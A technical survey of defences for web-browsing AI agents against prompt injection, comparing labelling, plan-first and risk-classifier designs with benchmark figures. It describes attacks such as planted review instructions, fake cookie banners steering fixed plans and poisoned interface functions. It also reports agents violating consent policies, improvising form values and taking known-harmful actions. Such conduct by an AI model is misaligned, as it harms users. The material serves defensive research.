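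*P*_T also fails for every later click on the shop's site, including the one that adds the machine to the cart. An agent that waited until the checkout page to reveal the answer would need fewer approvals. If the user had named an exact model, the agent wouldn't need the reviews and could buy the machine without approval.

SPIDES gives the agent more freedom on unfamiliar shops than ceLLMate does. The agent has to reveal a shop's text to use it, so the context becomes Untrusted straight away. But if the agent hasn't revealed any private data, *R*_ctx is still Public and *P*_F holds for every site. The agent can therefore compare prices at a dozen unknown shops without needing approval. When it tries to type the user's card number into one of them, *P*_F fails because the shop isn't among the card's authorised readers, and SPIDES prompts for approval.

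This depends on an accurate list of trusted sites, because SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on listed sites. If the user has a stored card at a shop they forgot to list, the agent could click "Place order" there without approval, since that click sends no data that SPIDES recognises as private.

The rules also don't limit the agent's own mistakes. While the context is Trusted, *P*_T allows the agent to accept an unwanted warranty or misread an $80 total as $50. It even allows the agent to type trusted private data into a form on a site outside the reader set, because no attacker has influenced the decision. Kolluri and colleagues likewise say that information-flow control in general can replace approvals that guard against attacks, but not those that guard against a model's errors.

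### MicroNet

To test SPIDES, its developers built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between origins, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to cause an unauthorised action and half to leak private data. The researchers ran each defence five times with each of five models.

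The attack tests assume the worst case. If a planted instruction reaches the model that chooses the actions, the test software replaces the model's choice with the attacker's. The results therefore measure what a defence allows when the agent follows every planted instruction it receives, and current models are much less likely to follow them. When Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5 resisted all of them and Claude Sonnet 5 followed two, both emails from a sender who imitated a colleague's address.

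In MicroNet, no attack succeeded against SPIDES. Attacks succeeded 53.2% to 73.2% of the time against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and 4.6% to 6.8% of the time against masking. SOPGuard did badly because many of the attacks stayed within one origin or needed only a click. One attack copies the user's recovery email address into their public profile, and it succeeded in all 25 runs with SOPGuard. SPIDES allowed the agent to type the address because the profile belongs to the same origin, but the click on "Save changes" required *P*_T and failed.

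Masking stopped all 50 attacks that used planted instructions. It failed only against the other six attacks, which planted false data and succeeded in 43.3% to 63.3% of attempts. The overall attack success rate under masking is therefore low partly because the benchmark contains few attacks of this kind.

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed, calculated from the separate results that *SPIDES* gives for tasks that do and don't depend on hidden data.

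| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | Masking | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 56.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 67.1% |

SPIDES lowered the scores of the first three models by 5 to 11 percentage points compared with no defence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher because hiding the attachments from the main model avoided some refusals, which has little to do with security. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some of the model's responses to attachments that contained passwords or phishing messages.

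The comparison is somewhat unfair to masking, because the version tested lacked the fallback that lets a user approve free text. When the researchers let masking's quarantined model return hidden free text, as in SPIDES, completion with GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 42.9% to 69.6% and no attack succeeded.

MicroNet is also a favourable setting for SPIDES because the same team produced the defence, the websites, the tasks, the attacks and the labels on the trusted sites. Real operators would make mistakes, and the tests don't measure how quickly those mistakes would worsen the results. SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of the model calls, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

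### Completion within *k* approvals

A task completion rate doesn't show how often the user had to step in. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count only the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. If there are *n* tasks and *v*ᵢ is the number of approvals that task *i* needed, then

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

Suppose an agent completes eight out of ten tasks: five with no approvals, two with one approval each, and one with six. Its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70%, and its TCR@6 is 80%. TCR@0 is the most relevant figure for a user who wants to leave the agent unattended.

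This measure changes how a strict defence compares with an ordinary agent. Many existing agents ask the user before every consequential action, so their normal completion rate depends on a user always being available. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office software, such an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini had a TCR@0 of 24.3%. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% with the same model. Prudentia takes into account the labels on its data and the actions they would block when it plans, so it can avoid revealing untrusted data unnecessarily.

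On WASP's browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed an average of 1.00 to 3.65 per task. But in these tasks the agent only has to comment on a post or upvote it, which it can do without reading untrusted text.

In MicroNet, SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, which interrupts the user less because it checks much less. The researchers also compared the defences after adding approvals to each one until it gave the same protection as SPIDES. With up to eight approvals allowed per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or masking with every model.

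SPIDES can also interrupt less often than SOPGuard in its normal form. One task was to check a discount on a speaker by looking up its usual price through a search engine. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs because the product's name had to move between sites, while SPIDES requested it in four.

All these figures, including the 0% attack success rate, assume a user who approves every legitimate request and refuses every harmful one. SPIDES carries out whatever the user approves, and real users make mistakes, especially after many requests. A defence that requests approval 1.84 times per task will therefore probably not stop every attack in practice.

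### Fewer questions for the user

Endorsement can reduce the number of approvals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines it as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten things to do. An agent that reveals the email without endorsement needs ten approvals, one per action. If the user endorses the email first, a single decision covers all ten. But the user must read the email carefully, because a planted line they overlook would also count as trusted.

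Seip and colleagues' agent, SA-CUA, endorses untrusted values without asking the user. A part of the system without access to the untrusted value derives the expected value from trusted sources, and ordinary code compares the two. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. If the planning model can also produce that name without access to the post, the names match and the agent can install the package. An attacker could make the check fail by changing the name in the post, but couldn't get their own package approved.

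No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in the researchers' tests. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, it completed 86.2% of the tasks in one set of attacks, compared with 95.4% for an unprotected agent. The gap was much larger on the ordinary tasks that Nikolić and colleagues had written for their ten websites, where SA-CUA completed 50.5% and the unprotected agent 90.9%. Some of these tasks require acting on information that no trusted source can confirm. Shopping often does too, because the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop, for example, meets the user's condition.

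### Who writes the labels

Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site to label GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. A CSS selector is a pattern that matches elements by their tag, class or other attributes, so one selector can cover every review on a site. Labelling a site this way is probably less work than writing a ceLLMate sitemap, because the labeller needs to know where other people's text appears but not what each button does. SPIDES requires more work, since operators must also decide who may read each piece of private data.

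Both systems rely on the operator to be honest and to label everything correctly, including after a redesign. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an element as Trusted and Public if neither it nor anything around it has a label. If a shop added a box for customers' questions and forgot to label it, the agent would treat whatever strangers wrote there as the shop's own text.

For sites whose operators don't label anything, Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the selectors. They first replaced all text on the page with its length, so that an attacker's words couldn't influence the model. They compared its choices with human labels for each type of element using F1, a score that combines false positives and false negatives and equals 1 when there are no errors.

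| Website | Correctly hidden | Hidden unnecessarily | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

Seip and colleagues got far worse results when they tested the same method on 115 captured web pages. It failed to hide 36.7% of the untrusted free text with GPT-5.6 Luna and 44.1% with Qwen3.8-27B. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Seip and colleagues counted individual elements instead of types and used a broader definition of untrusted content, which includes anything that someone other than the operator can change. Still, even a small fraction of these misses would be too many for a defence that depends on correct labels.

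SA-CUA instead starts with the whole page hidden, and a model writes rules for what to reveal. On the same pages, it exposed no untrusted free text, but it hid 56.3% of the trusted content with GPT-5.6 Luna and 76.9% with Qwen3.8-27B. A missing rule makes the agent less capable but doesn't expose it to an attack. That is a much better way to fail on an unfamiliar site, but an agent that can't see half of the site's own controls and text will often get stuck.

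*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) avoids much of this loss by having a model judge each control separately. When deciding whether the agent may use a button, the model receives only the user's task, the button and the chain of elements that contain it. A malicious review elsewhere on the page isn't in that chain, so it can't influence the decision. Prismata finds untrusted regions by reading the page from the outermost elements inward. If a container has the heading "Reviews" or a class name such as "review-card", it labels everything inside as untrusted before the model reads it.

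This relies on how developers usually build pages. Villa and colleagues used language models to annotate 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages. Only 1.2% contained an element an agent could click or fill in, and only 94 pieces, about 0.1%, had one without an earlier cue such as a heading.

In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. A small model that was already weak at ordinary WebArena tasks completed 26.6% of them with Prismata and 29.9% without it. For a set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost of model calls from $1.11 to $1.62 and made them take about 2.5 times as long in total. Villa and colleagues also compared six labelling models with a human expert on 20 pages. The expert would have allowed at least 93% of the elements that each model allowed, but the rest could still include the element an attacker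 needs.

Iqbal's objection to labelling pages in advance applies here too. On 65.8% of the home pages in that study, scripts from outside companies changed the site's own elements. GENTREE records such changes but treats customers' reviews as the shop's own content, an error that a few selectors could correct. A browser could therefore use its own record to identify changes made by outside scripts, and the operator's labels to identify reviews and comments.

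## Fixing the steps before the agent reads the page

With masking or SPIDES, an agent still chooses each step after looking at the current page. A stricter design has the agent write out all its steps before it opens the site. A malicious review on the site then can't add a step, because no model is choosing steps by the time the review is read. The agent also can't revise its steps if the site behaves unexpectedly, so it needs good information about the site beforehand.

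### A program written from the request alone

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that web agents should, by default, fix their steps before reading the page. In their compile-and-execute design, a model turns the user's request into a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The program may call a quarantined model to interpret text, but the answer only fills in a variable.

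They object that in the usual agent loop, the model reads strangers' text while choosing its next action. Writing the program in advance prevents what they call control-flow hijacking, in which planted text makes the agent do something outside the user's task. Outcome manipulation is still possible, in which false data changes the task's result, for example by getting the agent to buy an imitation watch instead of the brand the user wanted.

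For the coffee maker, the program might look like this, with invented function names:

```
machines = search_products("coffee maker")
choice = best_rated(machines, max_price=50)
add_to_cart(choice)
if checkout_total() < 50:
    place_order()
```

A review that tells the agent to ignore the budget has no effect here, because ordinary code compares the total with 50. If the user also wanted a machine that doesn't leak, the program would pass the reviews to a quarantined model. A planted review could then change which machine the program picks, but it couldn't remove the price check.

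ceLLMate also checks the price in code, but there a person wrote the rule once for every task. Here a model writes the check afresh each time. If it forgets the check, or compares the price before delivery, nothing else stops the order. Piet and colleagues point out that someone can at least inspect the program before it runs, which is impossible when the agent makes up its steps as it goes.

The program needs functions such as `place_order` instead of clicks, because the model can't predict where a button will be or what the next page will contain. Piet and colleagues therefore require a trusted interface for each site, meaning a list of named functions with documented inputs and effects. Some sites publish one, and for the rest a developer has to build it.

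The interface alone doesn't protect the user. A step-by-step agent with the same functions could call one to fetch reviews, then follow an instruction planted in them and call another to add something to the cart.

### Which tasks allow a program

Piet and colleagues sort web tasks into three classes and count how many WebArena tasks fall into each.

| Class | What it needs | Example | WebArena tasks |
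|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ordinary code | Add the best headphones under $200 to the cart | 699 (81%) |
| Safe with influence | A quarantined model to interpret text | Summarise the reviews of the best-rated headphones | 161 (19%) |
| Replan needed | New steps that depend on what the agent reads | Read my emails and complete all the action items | 0 |

Six annotators made these judgements by hand, and no agent attempted the tasks. One person labelled each site's tasks, and the whole group then reviewed all the labels. For each task, they asked whether someone could write the program in advance if the site had a complete and trusted interface. The total of 860 is higher than WebArena's 812 tasks, presumably because a task that involves two sites counts once for each site. The share of tasks that needed a model ranged from 9% for GitLab to 91% for Wikipedia.

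The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. WebArena has to check every result automatically, so it uses self-contained requests with correct outcomes known beforehand. A request such as "do what this email says" leaves the choice of task to whoever wrote the email, so it rarely fits such a benchmark. People do hand over such work, for example when they ask an assistant to deal with a colleague's comments on a document or fill in a form according to instructions in an attachment. WebArena can't show how common these requests are.

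A user can sometimes narrow a request like "Do whatever my boss asks" until a program can handle it. For example, "Accept any meeting my boss proposes if I'm free" lets an email trigger one action that the user chose, so the program can contain that branch from the start.

Even a task in the first class can fail because of a small detail. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, the program searches for a project called "COVID location tracker" and finds nothing, because the project's description lacks the word "tracker". A step-by-step agent would see the empty result and try a broader search, but a fixed program can do so only if its author thought of it.

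When a program gets stuck, they suggest that it stop and report the problem, or that a model rewrite it using an error code and the user's clarification. With the user's consent, the agent could also switch to working step by step with fewer permissions, such as access only to read-only functions.

### Baya

Several of the same researchers later built such an agent, Baya, which they describe in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They first made an interface by hand for each of four WebArena sites: GitLab, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a forum.

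The researchers began with the functions that each site already offers to other software. GitLab has 1,028 of these. The forum has only 16, enough for a third of its tasks, and none lets a program vote. To fill such gaps, the researchers added functions that operate a hidden browser through Playwright. The program calls both kinds in the same way.

Each function has a written contract that lists its input and output types, the conditions for calling it, the changes it makes and the errors it can return. The sites' own documentation was too unreliable for this purpose. The shop's documentation, for example, marks product options as optional, but adding clothes to the cart fails without a size and colour.

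For each task, a coding agent then writes a Python program in a sandbox with no access to websites or to the user's credentials. It searches a short catalogue of functions and opens the full descriptions of only the ones it needs, since GitLab's descriptions alone take up 1.8 megabytes. It also writes tests that run the program against simulated site responses. The tests can show that the program detects an error, but not that the real site will behave as expected.

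A separate process, which does have the logins, runs the finished program on the live site. If, for example, the program filters products by category and the shop's site returns a message that no such filter exists, Baya passes the message to the coding agent, which can revise the program up to three times.

An attacker could exploit error messages. If an error quoted a product's name, a seller could put an instruction in the name and wait for a program to fail on it. Baya therefore passes on only diagnostics that the interface itself produces, such as the name of a missing field, and never text from the site. This protection depends on whoever wrote the interface, because a single function that repeats a user's text in its error message would break it.

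A program that fails after placing an order could place it again on the next run, so the developer would need a record of purchases like the one Zhou and Zhang propose.

### Completion, attacks and delay

Baya's developers compared it with two step-by-step agents, one with a browser and the same interfaces as Baya, and one with only a browser. The table shows each measure of completion and attacks, averaged over three models.

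| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced a step | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Step by step, with interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

The completion rates come from 581 tasks. The researchers excluded 42 tasks that were vague or impossible and all 31 that involved more than one site. Excluding the multi-site tasks probably helps Baya, since the researchers expect step-by-step agents to remain better for work across many sites.

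Baya leads the agent with the same interfaces by 11 points, mostly because it completed about twice as many tasks on the forum. The next table uses the paper's results for only the other three sites.

| Model | Baya | Step by step, with interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.5% | 76.4% |

Excluding the forum, Baya does much better with one model, equally well with another and worse with the third. So agents can write the program first without completing far fewer tasks, but these results don't show that doing so generally makes them more capable.

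Some tasks favored the step-by-step agent and others favored the program. To repeat an old order, a person clicks "Reorder" in the order history. A program has to find the customer's number, identify the order, create a cart, add the item, supply the delivery and billing details and submit the order, and any of these steps can fail. But when the task was to report one customer's completed orders over four months, the step-by-step agent didn't filter by customer and returned someone else's figures, while Baya's program included the filter.

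Baya's programs seldom called a model to interpret text. Piet and colleagues' annotators had expected about 16% of tasks on these four sites to require one, but only 2.1% of Baya's 627 programs contained such a call, and 1.8% ran it. Many others used a fixed procedure for matching similar strings, which can't follow planted instructions. Some of these programs may have failed because they didn't use a model, though.

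The attack figures come from 84 WASP attacks per model. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to take a step towards the attacker's goal. Almost none of the attacks reached that goal, even against the agents with no defence. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash with interfaces on the forum, where 5.6% did. Baya's design is better evidence of its security than these figures, since the model that writes the program never receives the attacker's text.

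Baya also completed fewer of the legitimate tasks in some parts of this test. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the forum, it completed 61.1%, while the step-by-step agent with interfaces completed 91.7%.

The researchers compared Baya with masking on just one of the four sites, GitLab, because it was the only one with published masking rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 92.9% of 154 tasks and masking completed 75.3%, and both stopped every attack. The paper's summary table lists masking's 75.3% beside 77.8% for Baya, but the two aren't comparable because Baya's figure is an average over four sites and three models.

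Whether Baya is worth its price depends on the task. If a completed task is worth $2, as in the earlier example, Baya completes enough extra tasks to bring in 45 cents more per task than the browser-only agent, but its model fees are 54 cents higher. Giving the step-by-step agent the interfaces brings in 23 cents for 19 cents in fees. Neither calculation includes the cost of building the interfaces. Baya becomes cheaper if a user repeats a task often enough to reuse its program. A user who mainly wants protection from attacks may accept the fees anyway, though five and a half minutes is a long wait for a single purchase.

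### The work of building an interface

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* doesn't report how many hours this work took. It describes people reading each site's code and documentation, correcting the descriptions of functions, looking for actions available only through the web pages, and writing browser functions for those. This is clearly more work than labelling a site for masking. It is probably also more work than writing a ceLLMate sitemap, because a sitemap only has to recognise a request, while an interface has to make the request correctly.

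WebArena also makes this easier because its simulated sites don't change from month to month. For Amazon, an outsider would have to write most of the functions as browser routines and repair them whenever the pages changed.

Baya can't invent a function that nobody wrote, so a missing function makes some tasks impossible but doesn't help an attacker. A function that does too much is more of a problem. Piet and colleagues warn that a single checkout function could silently choose the delivery method and the card. A careful developer could use this to help the user by writing a checkout function that declines every optional extra, including the unwanted $6 warranty.

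A model could build the interface instead, by exploring the site and writing functions as it goes. But it would also read reviews and comments, and an instruction planted in them could end up inside a function. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, a function described as fetching reviews also sends data to an attacker. Every later program that called this function would send data to the attacker too, even though the model that wrote the program had read nothing malicious. The skills that agents learn by exploring live sites carry the same risk.

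Piet and colleagues suggest building functions from the site's source code, or from test accounts that contain no text written by strangers. A tool could then check that each function sends only the requests its description mentions, and a person could review the function before use. They consider doing this for many sites, and keeping up with updates, an unsolved problem.

### Planning without an interface

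Without an interface, an agent can still plan ahead, and the least strict way is to treat the plan as advice. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) had a model write a numbered plan from the request and the starting page, then repeated the plan to it at every step. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, this agent completed 36.29% of WebArena's tasks, while a step-by-step agent completed 38.41%. The planning agent was more likely to carry out the action it had announced (89% against 82%). But the model still reads each page before it acts, so text planted there can still make it abandon the plan.

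The agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) operates a whole desktop, including the browser, and must follow a plan written in advance. The planning model never sees the screen and writes a single program with a branch for each situation it expects. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and finds the coordinates of buttons. Another quarantined call answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answers determine which branch runs.

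Nobody has to prepare anything for a particular site, but the plans become very long. They averaged 213 lines of code, with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Plans for AgentDojo, where agents call named functions, averaged 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches. Roughly half the steps in the desktop plans were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that the method retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. This figure is generous because it covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved as an ordinary agent, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the rate was 28.4%.

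An agent can reasonably try five times to change a font size if there is a way to tell which attempt worked, but trying five times to check out at an online shop is a bad idea because two attempts might succeed and place duplicate orders.

Better planners would probably raise these scores. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 as the planner solved 12, more than any of the other eight models. The choice of vision model mattered much less. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, a low figure compared with Baya's.

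### Steering a fixed plan

A binding plan has a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Because many sites show a cookie banner, most plans include a step to find the banner and click to close it. The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The vision model found it, and the program, following its plan exactly, clicked it and arrived at the attacker's site.

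One defence, comparing the screenshot with the page's code, exposed the fake in simple image advertisements but not in interactive ones, where the attacker could also rewrite the code around it. Another defence used a second model, which had trouble catching fake banners without also rejecting legitimate pages. Baya is less exposed to this attack because its functions have fixed targets, and no model looks for a button while the program runs.

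Zingrillo and colleagues measured how serious the weakness is with their own benchmark, STEER-Bench. Its attacks succeeded in 90.5% of 74 set-ups against an ordinary step-by-step agent and in 87.8% against Foerster and colleagues' design. Fixing the plan therefore gave almost no protection against attacks written to target that approach.

COBRA, their own system, adds limits to each branch of the plan. Before the agent opens any page, a model lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. A branch that compares prices might be allowed to search three shops but not order from them. Permissions end when the program leaves the branch. No attack in STEER-Bench succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of its performance on ordinary tasks. The limits clearly blocked most of these attacks, since 174 of 199 succeeded when the researchers switched off the relevant protection for each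 group.

COBRA doesn't check whether the program was right to enter a branch. If a page misleads the vision model about the total, the program can enter the branch that buys the coffee maker and will have permission to buy it. The planner is supposed to notice beforehand when the user's consent depends on something only untrusted content can establish, and ask the user about it. COBRA also still needs a sitemap to limit single operations, so it recovers only some of the generality that Baya gives up.

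### An agent with one job

If an agent does only one job, a person can write its steps by hand. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes an agent built this way for the *Journal of AI Research*. Before sending any submission to reviewers, the journal's staff check that it is a PDF in the journal's format, that the submission system lists all its authors in the right order, and that the authors have answered three questions.

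LEASH divides the work into very small tasks and checks the page before and after each one. To enter a username, for example, the agent confirms that the page has a username field, types the name, and then confirms that the field contains it. If either check fails, the agent stops and waits for the next run. A model carries out the steps from descriptions such as "the Login button", so the agent should keep working if the site's developers rename a field in the code.

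The order of the steps is fixed, as in Baya, but a model reads the live page to perform each one, so text planted on the page could still mislead it. The check afterwards can't undo anything. If the agent clicked "Reject" instead of "View", it might notice only after the journal had rejected the paper.

A simpler limit on that danger is that none of the written steps accepts or rejects a paper. The agent enters its verdict and reasons in a spreadsheet, and a person confirms the verdict and acts on it. An author who hid an instruction in a PDF could perhaps get a favourable entry in the spreadsheet, but the person would still have to agree.

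The agent began work on the live site in October 2025, and the researchers checked its first 91 decisions. A paper can have several faults, so the rows of the table add up to more than 91.

| Verdict | Papers | Wrong verdicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for review | 33 | 1 | 96.97% |
| Author list incorrect | 17 | 2 | 88.24% |
| Not a PDF | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Format incorrect | 26 | 4 | 84.62% |
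| Questions not answered | 16 | 3 | 81.25% |
| All papers | 91 | 9 | 90.11% |

Most of the errors had little to do with operating the website. To save time and money, the agent looked only at the first page of each PDF, which in resubmitted papers was often a letter about the changes. It also criticised the quality of authors' answers, although its instructions were only to check that the answers existed. More checks on buttons and fields wouldn't fix either problem. The 90.11% covers only the verdicts the agent delivered and excludes runs that stopped early, so it isn't a task completion rate.

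Michelson and colleagues also tried Perplexity's Comet on the task. They didn't want to give it privileged access to the real site, so they built a local copy with five sample papers. They ran each agent three times. LEASH judged every paper correctly in all three runs. Comet did so in one run and got 60% right in another. In the remaining run, it had trouble opening a PDF, made up six web addresses, tried to call a programming interface on the site, and never finished.

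The made-up addresses led only to error pages, but on the real site one of them might have worked. A list of permitted domains wouldn't have prevented this, because Comet was guessing at pages on the journal's own site. Three runs with five papers can't show how often Comet does such things, and the researchers call the comparison illustrative. It also compared an agent that had hand-written steps for this site with one that had a single general prompt, and the version of Comet it used is now over a year old.

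### The case for specialised agents

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues that developers should give up on general browsing agents and build specialised ones. He founded FillApp and bases his argument on a year of running a browser agent commercially, so he has practical experience but also a business interest in the answer.

He argues that no model can reliably ignore planted instructions, and that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank and email. Code therefore has to set the limits, and they can be tight only if the developer knows what the agent is for, which means giving each agent one kind of job.

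He describes three types of agent. An assistant agent reads and explains pages but can't click or type. A research agent can move around a list of permitted sites and type into search boxes, but can't press anything labelled "send", "post" or "delete". A data-entry agent can fill in particular forms and often can't leave the site.

One limit he proposes blocks clicks on elements whose labels contain words such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer" until the user confirms. This works on any site in the same language as the word list, but with only his example words it would miss a "Place order" button. A stronger limit removes the private inbox from LinkedIn's accessibility tree before the model receives it, so a recruiting agent never sees the messages and can't leak them. As with AC4A, somebody first has to find the inbox in LinkedIn's code.

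He also adds a version number to every element reference, so a click meant for "Cancel" fails if the reference now points to a "Delete" button. Like Playwright's expiring references, this needs no knowledge of the site, so general agents can use it too.

As evidence for his architecture, Vardanyan reports that his agent completed 45 of the 53 challenges in WebGames, or about 85%, compared with 95.7% for people and about 50% for the best earlier agent. This result doesn't support specialisation, because the tested agent was working as a general agent, with a full set of browser tools and a wide range of puzzles. Of its eight failures, five required finer vision, two required fast reactions and one required precise control of the cursor. Restricting the agent to a narrower range of tasks would not have fixed any of them. The test also included no attacks on the agent, so the score provides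 no evidence about security.

His security argument doesn't depend on the score. An agent with no access to email can't send any, even if an attacker has completely fooled it. This approach applies least privilege once per job, rather than once per task as in ceLLMate, and a developer can take time to get it right. Newer models resist planted instructions better, which weakens his premise but doesn't remove it.

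Specialisation works less well when a task combines different jobs. A recruiter may want an agent to read profiles and then write to the best candidates. If separate agents do the reading and writing, either the recruiter copies the results from one to the other, or the agents exchange text that can contain a planted instruction. Specialisation also doesn't help a user buy a coffee maker from a shop they discovered this morning, because nobody will have built an agent for that shop. The approach suits repeated work on one site, like the office's 40 invoices a day.

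## Checking actions one by one and asking the user

A model or a person can check each action an agent proposes and decide whether it should go ahead. These checks work on any website, even a shop the user discovered this morning that has no sitemap, labels or specialised agent, because nobody has to describe the site in advance. But they depend on judgement, which can be wrong.

### Policies written into the prompt

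The simplest check is to add rules in ordinary language to the agent's prompt and let the agent judge its own actions. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works on 375 tasks in GitLab, a shop's administration pages and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The tasks come with 3,057 policies in total, such as asking the user before deleting a record, or keeping new projects private even if the user wants them public. The agent receives the active policies again with every page it sees, and code later checks its actions against them.

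A plain completion rate can't show whether the agent followed such rules. In an example from *PROBE* (2026), a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and the agent finds a valid one and books it immediately. An ordinary benchmark counts this as a success, even if the policy required the agent to confirm the itinerary and the price first. Levy and colleagues therefore also measure completion under policy, or CuP. If *C*ₜ is 1 when the agent finishes task *t* and 0 otherwise, and *V*ₜ is the number of policy violations, then for *T* tasks

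CuP = (number of tasks with *C*ₜ = 1 and *V*ₜ = 0) / *T*.

Three agents based on GPT-4o finished 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so about 38% of the finished tasks involved a violation. The rate of finishing without a violation was 18.2% for tasks with one active policy and 7.1% for tasks with five or more, although the overall completion rate hardly changed. Most violations came from failing to ask for consent or from improvising, for example by making up a value for a form.

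GPT-4o is an old model, and current agents would probably finish many more of these tasks. *SkillHarness* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test a newer system. But a low violation count can also mean that an agent is too weak to reach the point where it could violate a policy. WebVoyager, the weakest of the three agents, had the smallest gap between completion (12.8%) and CuP (10.3%) because it seldom reached the pages where the policies applied. Similarly, in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tested newer models on customer-management software, the model that respected the most prohibitions (95.2%) ranked 14th out of 16 in overall performance.

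An agent may also fail to apply what it knows. *SEAM* (2026) reports that computer-use agents often open the page containing the fact that makes an action harmful, can recognise the harm, and take the action anyway. When the fact was in an email that the agents didn't need to open for the task, they rarely opened it, and more than 90% of runs ended in the harmful action. In eight of the nine runs where the agent did open the email, it stopped.

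### Predicting what a click will do

A developer can instead have a separate model judge each action by predicting its consequences. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for training such risk classifiers. Annotators explored 193 live websites for up to an hour each and labelled 4,939 actions with one of three risk levels.

| Risk | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No lasting effect | Opening a page, typing a review without posting it |
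| Low | Minor, reversible and limited to the user | Adding an item to the cart, logging out |
| High | Significant or irreversible, or may affect others | Posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account |

The classifier receives the page and the proposed action and predicts the action's risk. The user chooses the risk level at which the agent must pause. If the user chooses high, an agent buying a coffee maker should pause only before it places the order. If the user chooses low, the agent should also pause before it adds the machine to the cart.

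Models without special training did badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 38% to 59% of the high-risk actions, depending on the test and whether it saw a screenshot or the accessibility tree. Zheng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,982 actions from 115 websites. The table shows its results with screenshots.

| Source of the test actions | High-risk actions caught before training | High-risk actions caught after training | All risk levels correct after training |
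|---|---|---|---|
| Websites used in training | 20.2% | 83.2% | 86.7% |
| New websites of a familiar kind | 21.1% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Rarely visited websites | 14.0% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Social and entertainment websites, absent from training | 22.3% | 66.8% | 75.2% |

The trained model did no worse on unfamiliar websites than on familiar ones, but it did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of websites, where it missed a third of the high-risk actions. The figures for rarely visited websites are rough because they come from only 143 actions. Newer models would probably do better throughout, but the tests included no deliberate attacks.

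The classifiers often based their ratings on a button's label. They rated clicking "Checkout" as high-risk, although it may only open the next page. They also flagged intermediate steps in a passport application, although those steps took effect only when the agent clicked "Submit". The semantic gap therefore remains, because the effect of a click is still a model's guess.

A risk level also doesn't show whether the user wants the action. Placing an order is high-risk even if the user asked for exactly that order. Adding an unwanted $6 warranty to the cart would presumably be low-risk, like adding any other item.

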